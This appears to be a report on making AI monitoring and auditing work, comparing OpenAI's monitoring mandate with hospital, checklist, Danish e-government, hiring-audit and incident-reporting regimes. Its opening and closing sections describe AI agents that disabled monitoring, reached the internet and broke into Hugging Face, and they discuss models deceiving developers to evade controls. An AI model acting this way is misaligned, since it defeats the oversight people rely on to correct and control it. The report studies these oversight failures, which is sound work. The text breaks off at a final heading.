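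OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, a rigorous argument based on evidence, as a goal. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported stronger isolation for training and evaluation, which the company had tested by having its strongest models try to get out.

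OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as ended and the computers reject its next request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all requests by default. That protection covers all frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other work.

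Refusing requests by default matters because OpenAI's internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. But the 35 seconds start only after someone or something decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, because the delay was in making that decision.

A second announcement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If that rule had existed in May, it would have removed the choice staff faced when they saw forbidden internet access. These descriptions all come from OpenAI, so outsiders can't yet judge how consistently it follows the new rules.

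### How the four explanations fit

OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not these evaluations, so some difference between the two kinds of work must explain why.

Doubts about the monitors' quality were probably not the main reason. Seven months before the incident, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also trusted the monitors enough to use them on most internal coding work. Staff may still have thought that the monitors would raise too many false alarms in a hacking test or take too much work to connect. Both explanations are inferences, since OpenAI gives neither.

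Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that people left the monitors off because they feared what the monitors would reveal, though a company would be unlikely to publish such a motive. OpenAI was already monitoring its employees' coding agents, which could also produce embarrassing records, so fear would explain the difference only if OpenAI had some reason to fear the evaluations more.

There is better evidence for the explanation that OpenAI had limited capacity to run the monitors. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The ExploitGym agents also reasoned at great length, which would have made them expensive to monitor. The company says its wider security changes caused great cost and delay.

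The team running the evaluations may have lacked the computing budget or authority to use the monitors, but OpenAI as a whole evidently had the resources. Within about a month of discovering the attack, it had moved staff to security and safety work, paused some of its training and made monitoring compulsory.

OpenAI's published rules best fit the explanation that no one was required to run the monitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached a "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models released outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones. Neither provision required chain-of-thought monitoring of an evaluation of an unreleased research model. OpenAI may have had stricter unpublished rules, but if so, its staff did not follow them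 here.

The 2025 rule also made the safeguard compulsory only once a model reached a dangerous level. A company learns whether a model has reached that level by testing it, so the riskiest test may happen before the safeguard is required. The August rule reduces this problem by starting at the level of a model that OpenAI already sells, but staff still have to estimate how capable a new model is before they test it.

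Coverage expanded after OpenAI made monitoring compulsory, as the mandate explanation predicts. But the rule coincided with a public embarrassment, several state investigations and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Any of these could have led OpenAI to extend its monitoring without a formal rule.

Internal records from before July could help show whether the monitors did not run because OpenAI lacked capacity or because no rule required them. If a team asked to monitor the evaluations and managers refused because of the cost, the main obstacle was how OpenAI allocated its resources. If nobody asked, a rule would have forced someone to consider monitoring them.

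## Do mandates produce real use outside AI?

The effect of OpenAI's monitoring rule is hard to measure because so much else changed at the same time. Researchers in health care and public administration have had better chances to measure what happens when a government requires people to use a tool or pays them to use it. In the three cases below, recorded use rose quickly, but it is much less certain that the tools achieved what the governments wanted.

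### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

In 2008, 9.4% of American hospitals outside the federal system had electronic health records. By 2015, 83.8% did, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and use them in specified ways. Hospitals could legally stay on paper, so this was an incentive rather than a strict mandate, though the government later added penalties.

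Hospitals might have bought these systems anyway as the software improved. To test this, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used data from 2008 to 2015 to compare 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with 851 that could not, according to Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* (2017). Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible. The table shows how many percentage points adoption rose each year, using figures from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

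| Hospitals | Before payments began | After payments began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Difference | 3.1 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It takes the 11-point increase among eligible hospitals and subtracts the 3.2 points by which adoption also sped up at hospitals that got nothing, presumably for other reasons. That leaves 7.8 points a year, where a plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 11 to the payments. Over five years this adds up to about 39 points, or roughly half of the total rise since 2008.

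The estimate assumes that, without the payments, adoption would have sped up equally in both groups. Eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, so they might have pulled further ahead anyway. Some may also have put off buying a system in 2009 and 2010 until the money was available, which would exaggerate the effect. But the payments may have led suppliers to improve their products for everyone, in which case the subtraction removes part of the program's effect. None of this seems likely to account for the whole difference.

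The study can't show whether hospitals had lacked money or motivation, because the payments provided both. The government also created 62 regional centers to support adoption and allocated $657 million to the effort in 2010, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

The program aimed to get hospitals to use the records systems as well as adopt them. To be paid, hospitals had to demonstrate "meaningful use" by reaching minimum thresholds for a list of functions. About 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*. But the program defined success by processes, such as collecting data, adopting secure email and tracking the number of messages, and some critics called it a "check the box" exercise. The requirements often had little to do with how clinicians worked, and none concerned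 patients' health. Hospitals adopted the required functions before more advanced ones.

Research on patient outcomes is mixed. Most studies find some benefit, such as fewer complications or lower costs, but one found no effect on quality or cost and another found that costs rose, according to *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs*. Reaching the meaningful use threshold has not been shown to change spending per patient, according to *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*. The evidence on safety is stronger, but it comes mostly from comparing hospitals with full electronic records to those with few or none, and the two groups also differ in other ways.

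High use is also weak evidence that a system is easy to work with, because once a hospital has given up paper, its doctors have to use the software whether it helps them or slows them down. Poor design can persist after full adoption, as it did with the drug alerts that doctors overrode about nine times out of ten. Adler-Milstein herself said the program might not yet feel like money well spent "given the many challenges with EHRs", though she expected it to after another decade of improvements, according to Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records* (2017).

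### Surgical checklists before and after Ontario's rule

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by almost half when the checklist was tested in eight hospitals in eight countries.

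Many health systems then adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterward.

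| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The small fall in deaths in Ontario could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out a benefit as large as the one in the original study but not a modest one. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist.

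One possible explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals themselves reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and never less than 98% after that. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the list. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such near-perfect figures in an editorial. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

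Deaths in the eight hospitals fell by 47%. If the checklist works only when staff complete it fully, and Ontario's teams did so as often as the Dutch (39% of the time), deaths in Ontario should have fallen by roughly 0.39 × 47% = 18%. That is close to the largest reduction consistent with the Ontario data. Careless use could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if it was very common in hospitals that reported 98% compliance.

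Training also differed between the original study and Ontario. Each of the eight original hospitals had a local investigator to lead the project, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector. The researchers sent a training video, held a teleconference with each local team and visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of educational program or special effort, but the province required no formal team training. Most other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training, so the training may explain some of the benefit attributed to the checklist.

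Urbach suggested that hospitals may get less from a checklist when a government imposes it than when they choose it themselves, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. The Ontario data give this little support. Urbach and colleagues treated early adoption as a sign of enthusiasm, and the early adopters' results were no better than those of hospitals that started later. Early adoption is only a rough sign of enthusiasm, though, because the ministry's plans may have prompted some of the early adopters.

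It is less likely that the researchers measured too soon. They began counting three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, whereas Haynes and colleagues began in the first week. Longer and shorter periods gave similar results.

The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most similar to Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. At one of these hospitals, staff completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Those six steps can't explain the improvement. It might have come from better communication within the team, since the checklist also called for introductions and briefings,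 or from extra attention or chance.

An exaggerated first result and careless use in Ontario could both be part of the explanation. Urbach and colleagues had no independent observations from the operating rooms, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

### Compulsory digital services in Denmark

Denmark required people to deal with the state online. The government phased in compulsory online self-service for 89 types of application and notification between 2012 and 2015. From November 2014, residents aged 15 and over also had to receive official letters in a digital mailbox called Digital Post unless they were exempt. One aim was to save money. Reporting a change of address in person could cost the authorities up to 30 times as much as reporting it online, according to the Danish Agency for Digitisation's *The Digital Path*.

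The Danish Agency for Digitisation's *Resultater for overgangen til digital kommunikation 2011-2015* (2016) reports that authorities used the system for 20% of the letters that could be sent digitally in 2011 and 77% in 2015. In areas where digital self-service was compulsory, people completed 87% of about 11.5 million transactions online, against a target of 80%.

Some compulsory services remained far below the target. Only 17% of pensioners' applications for personal and health supplements arrived online, and the share was 37% for replacement driver training certificates. According to the Danish Agency for Digitisation, drivers who needed a replacement had often also lost their other documents, including the login they needed to apply online.

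Denmark had no comparison group, so the effect of compulsion is less certain than the effect of the American payments. According to *The Exercise of Mandate*, by Yasuoka, Nielsen and Iversen, Sweden and the Netherlands had similar internet habits but lower use of online government services. This suggests that the requirement mattered, but Denmark also had other advantages. For example, its banks used the same login as the state, so most people already knew how to use it.

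The figure for letters sent also measures the authorities' activity rather than citizens' use. The government enrolled everyone who had no exemption, which raised the share of people signed up from about 70% in January 2014 to about 90% in November. By March 2015, a quarter of a million of the 4.2 million people enrolled were ignoring their digital post (The Copenhagen Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015)). Recipients aged 15 to 17 were the worst group in 2017, when 21% of them did not open their post, compared with 7.1% of those aged 85 and over. One researcher suggested that young people understand technology but not bureaucracy.

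People could apply for an exemption from Digital Post for reasons such as a disability, a language barrier or having no computer with internet access, according to *Paper- or Web-Based Questionnaire Invitations as a Method for Data Collection*. About half a million people were exempt in early 2015. The Agency for Digital Government's *Numbers and Statistics* shows that the number had fallen to 238,479 by early 2026, or about 5% of those eligible for Digital Post.

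Many of the people who most needed exemptions did not have them. For *Digital by default*, Schou and Pors observed staff at one Danish citizen service center and interviewed staff at seven others. Exempt people were often older and had money and family to help them. The people with the most trouble had signed up or been enrolled automatically, and official statistics counted them as digital, but they could not manage the system. Staff described many of them as homeless, addicted, unemployed or otherwise vulnerable. Official letters in the digital mailbox were legally binding, so someone who never opened them could lose benefits.

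Service centers that had once handled people's cases became places where staff taught them to use websites. A visit to the front desk took three to five minutes, while a computer session with a staff member took about 20. Suppose a center used to handle 100 visits of four minutes each. If 80 of those people now manage alone and the other 20 each need a 20-minute session, staff spend 400 minutes either way. The actual savings depend on how many people need help and on whether the visits concern similar tasks.

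Some of the work moved outside government, to relatives who helped older people with their taxes and benefits and to volunteers who taught at IT cafés in public libraries. Yasuoka and colleagues, one of whom works for the agency that ran the program, count this informal help among the reasons for the program's success. *Frictional infrastructures*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, describes the same help as unrecognized labor that puts pressure on families and voluntary organizations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a program can reach its target partly by relying on people's time without counting it.

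*Digitalization and administrative burdens* reports that compulsory self-service at first made applying for pensions and parental leave harder for many people, but that the authorities later made it easier. In a separate case, *How to migrate citizens online and reduce traffic* reports that single parents applying for benefits used the online application more and phoned less after authorities coordinated their website, phone lines and other channels.

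### What separates use from paperwork

A mandate is most likely to change behavior when outsiders can see whether people comply. When a Dane applies for a benefit online, the application itself proves to the authority that the person used the online system. A completed surgical checklist looks the same whether the team discussed each item or a nurse filled it in afterward. With an AI monitor, outsiders can see only part of compliance. Its logs can show which sessions it checked, but a record that an engineer closed an alert doesn't show that the engineer investigated it. A mandate is therefore likely to increase a monitor's coverage more reliably than it improves the response to alerts.

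A mandate's effect also depends on what it requires. American hospitals delivered the activities that the government paid for, but these did not always help patients. Requiring a result would avoid this problem, but serious harm is often too rare to measure in a single organization. The median Ontario hospital performed about 650 operations in three months, so at the average death rate it would have about five deaths. If that number fell to three, nobody could tell whether the hospital had become safer or had been lucky. The same is true of an AI company that has one serious incident every few years.

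A requirement could instead specify performance on a test. A regulator or a company's own safety team could plant harmful actions among an AI agent's ordinary work and require staff to detect and stop, say, 90% of them within an hour. Staff could not satisfy such a rule with paperwork alone, although they might learn to recognize the planted actions.

All three mandates came with support, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Denmark is still informative because much of its support came first. Officials assessed existing services for ease of use 12 months before making them compulsory, which left time to redesign the bad ones. They also spent 10% of the program's budget on informing the public. Yasuoka and colleagues conclude that conditions like these mattered more than the obligation itself, and note that compulsory identity systems met strong resistance in Japan and the Faroe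 Islands. A company that orders its teams to run a monitor without first fixing its false alarms, or deciding who will review the alerts, would be skipping this preparation. The reviewing would probably fall to engineers who already have other work, much as the extra work in Denmark fell to families.

Finally, someone outside the regulated organization needs to check a sample of the work. Ontario published each hospital's figures, which gave hospitals a reason to report high compliance whether or not their surgical teams had changed anything, as decoupling theory would predict. The sample can be small. An inspector who reviewed recordings of 100 randomly chosen operations could easily distinguish a hospital that completed the checklist 98% of the time from one that completed it 39% of the time. For an AI monitor, an inspector could draw 100 alerts at random and ask what staff did about each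 one.

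## What have laws on AI auditing and incident reporting achieved?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have some of their AI hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. In more than a year of searching, researchers found audits from only 31 organizations. The number the law required is hard to determine because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

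Laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents are newer and have so far given the public little information. A US order requiring reports of automated-vehicle crashes has produced much more, partly because a crash is easy to recognize.

### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must get it independently audited each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that the tool will assess them. The employer does not have to offer a human assessment instead unless another law requires one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

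The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the earlier example of a hiring system that passed 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

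That second method can miss a large difference in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which means the two groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women's chance of an interview is about 0.11 times men's.

The law sets no minimum ratio. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule), but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors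 can usually inspect the software or its training data.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

An employer can therefore stop being covered by the law without changing its software. If the tool's score counts for 40% of the employer's decision, and experience and test results count for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer cuts the score to 30%, raises experience to 40%, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions, the law no longer applies. The same program still ranks the applicants, and outsiders can't see the weights.

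*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and for notices telling candidates about a tool. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
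| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers don't measure the rate of violations. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, kept it private, or never heard of the law. Only some of these break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't.

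Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 published an audit. Compliance with the duty to publish could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 267, to 100%, if it covered only those 14. The sample doesn't represent all employers, because it came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. It also included some employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which would make publication look more common than it is. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

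When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping an unaudited tool in New York spares applicants there from it, but a company that keeps using it in other cities still has not had it audited.

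### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison can't show what share of companies broke it.

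The early audit results looked very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer took down a report that included ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

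Withholding a bad audit result can make financial sense for an employer. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could be used as evidence in it. An employer that fears such a case may prefer to risk the fine, much as a company may avoid keeping records that a court could later demand.

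Results were worse in the larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

Missing information makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those people out. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x applicants of unknown background might all belong to it, its true selection rate lies between

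S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 40 of the 100 known women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that they were distributed like the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves considerable doubt about a question the audits were meant to settle.

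Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules let auditors use invented or outside data ("test data") when there isn't enough data from real use, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores were randomly generated. Random scores will be about equal for men and women, even if the tool itself favors one group. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants.

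Employers did not reliably keep to the annual schedule either. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's general helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

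Even a working helpline would probably have received few complaints, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. Academics and civil liberties lawyers had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so the department checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not review those that had published nothing.

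The Comptroller found that the department made little use of two oversight tools available to it, a workbook on how to investigate such cases and specialists in the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had little chance of seeing such evidence when most of the test complaints were misrouted. A shortage of money also explains only part of what happened, because asking colleagues for advice costs little.

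The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so stricter enforcement would bring the firm business.

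Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained money, staff and a new research division, and Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. If a lack of resources was the main obstacle, the department's reviews under Local Law 144 should now become more frequent and thorough. But even with a larger budget, it won't learn how much weight an employer gives a score unless it demands the employer's records.

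### Audits that meet the standard and miss the question

"Audit-washing" means using an audit to make an inadequate system look trustworthy. It can happen without fraud, because an auditor may follow every rule and still leave out what people most need to know.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined a case where the stakes are high. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyze samples that may contain DNA from several people. The software compares two explanations of a sample, for example that it came from the suspect and two strangers, or from three strangers. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

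probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the results if the suspect did not.

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. Prosecutors present such figures to juries.

The software is more reliable for a sample with plenty of DNA from two unrelated people than for a degraded one from five people, some of them related. A laboratory therefore has to test the software before using it, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how. Jin and colleagues interpret the standard's main purpose as establishing which types of sample the laboratory can analyze reliably with the software and which it should not analyze with it at all. Judges have excluded results from samples that fell outside a laboratory's tested limits.

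The researchers read five audit reports, more than 280 pages in total, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. All five could be read as meeting the standard. None used the errors it found to set limits on the types of sample the software should analyze.

The standard's vague wording made this possible. It directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" what happens if an analyst enters the wrong number of contributors, but not to measure how often analysts' wrong guesses produce wrong results. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories avoided the problem in their main tests by giving the software the correct number, which nobody knows in a real case.

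Laboratories also didn't have to say beforehand what level of error would be unacceptable. Maryland's report recorded that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of comparisons and concluded that it had performed "as expected", though a defense lawyer or a prosecutor might have expected a different error rate. Other reports stated, without any test, that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors.

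Jin and colleagues deliberately used the most generous reading of each requirement, so the study shows what the standard permits, and an official assessor might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claimed to meet the standard, and three came out before it existed. All five concerned the same program, STRmix, and there may be around 100 such reports in the United States. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence.

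The dates support one of the study's more worrying conclusions. If laboratories could satisfy the standard with work that predated it, the standard may have endorsed existing practice without improving it. At least one federal judge has treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

New York's hiring audits have the same weakness. An audit can meet the city's rules with pooled data and a comparison of median scores, which don't show applicants whether a particular employer's use of a tool is unfair. A better rule would require the auditor to state where the tool failed and the employer to say what it will do about it.

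### Public registers of government AI

Governments have also struggled to get their own departments to disclose the algorithms they use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes an algorithm, its purpose and its risks. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the public register held only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the low number that March. As with Local Law 144, nobody knows how many records are missing, because there is no complete list of the government's algorithms.

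US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a presidential order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 20 agencies' lists in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024. They were supposed to have safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, in place by December 2024 for uses that could affect people's rights or safety, but they obtained extensions of up to a year for about 200 of those uses. In April 2025 a new administration replaced those rules with similar ones for "high-impact" AI, with a deadline of April 2026. Under the new rules, an agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can waive a safeguard.

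New York City also relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use. A city spokesperson told the New York politics news outlet City & State (2026) that the list of these tools published in March 2026 had a record number of entries. This could mean agencies were using more AI, reporting it more fully, or both.

Despite their gaps, these registers have one advantage over the hiring law. If a register shows that a department uses an algorithm it has never tested, a journalist or legislator has a specific question to ask. They have no such lead when an employer discloses nothing.

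### Compulsory reports of AI incidents

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. It also protects some whistleblowers. New York State's RAISE Act closely resembles it. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

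| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
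| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Set by each member country | In effect postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

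In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to the postponement shown in the last row. It delays the main rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August of that year. A duty to report incidents in high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

EU and California law differ more in which incidents must be reported than in how quickly. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries caused by a stolen model or by a developer's loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.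 It also covers a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Because OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in would probably meet California's definition of a reportable incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Company lawyers could dispute both points past the 15-day reporting deadline. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June would be even less likely to qualify, although that warning could have prevented the attack. Laws with such high thresholds collect information about disasters but miss most near misses, the kind of event that pilots report to NASA confidentially.

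The public has no good way yet to judge how fully companies report AI incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Other developers therefore can't learn from a report unless the state passes on what it learned. A low first total could mean either few incidents or little reporting, as could a low count of reports inside a company.

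### Why car crashes are easier to report

In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the more serious crashes involving cars with advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes, and since 2025 they have had five.

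NHTSA publishes the crash reports as a downloadable dataset, with some details removed. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 of cars with driver assistance. Researchers and journalists have used the data since, and the agency has used the reports to decide which vehicles to investigate.

The company must report a crash if the system was on, but it can leave it to others to work out whether its software was the cause. The 30-second rule also stops a company from omitting a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

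Other people usually know about a crash as well. There may be an injured person, a damaged car, a police report, an insurance claim or a video. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The false reporting was risky from the start because both the victim and the car's own cameras could provide evidence of the dragging.

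A failure of a general-purpose model often has no clear moment of impact. Imagine that a chatbot gives 1,000 people the wrong dose of a common medicine. Most ignore the advice, but 20 take the wrong dose, and two of those go to a hospital a week later. The hospitals don't know about the chatbot, the two patients don't know about each other, and the developer sees 1,000 ordinary conversations. It is also unclear whether this counts as one incident or 1,000. The same answer might be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so the developer can't identify the failure from the text alone.

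The crash data are also hard to compare across companies. A company whose cars automatically send it data will learn about more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so its record may look worse. The dataset also doesn't include the number of miles each company's vehicles drove. If one company reports 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 20 in 1 million, the second has four times the crash rate, but the first would look worse to a reader who sees only the reports.

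Regulators could still borrow the order's main idea for AI agents, whose actions leave clearer traces than a chatbot's advice does. A rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches a network it was supposed to be cut off from, gains administrator access without permission, or switches off a monitor. Engineers can check for these events in logs without first agreeing whether the agent meant harm or how close it came to a catastrophe. OpenAI's own rule on monitoring, adopted in August 2026, would help detect them. Such a law would produce more reports of minor problems, so the agency receiving them would need enough staff to sort them.

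### What expected regulation does

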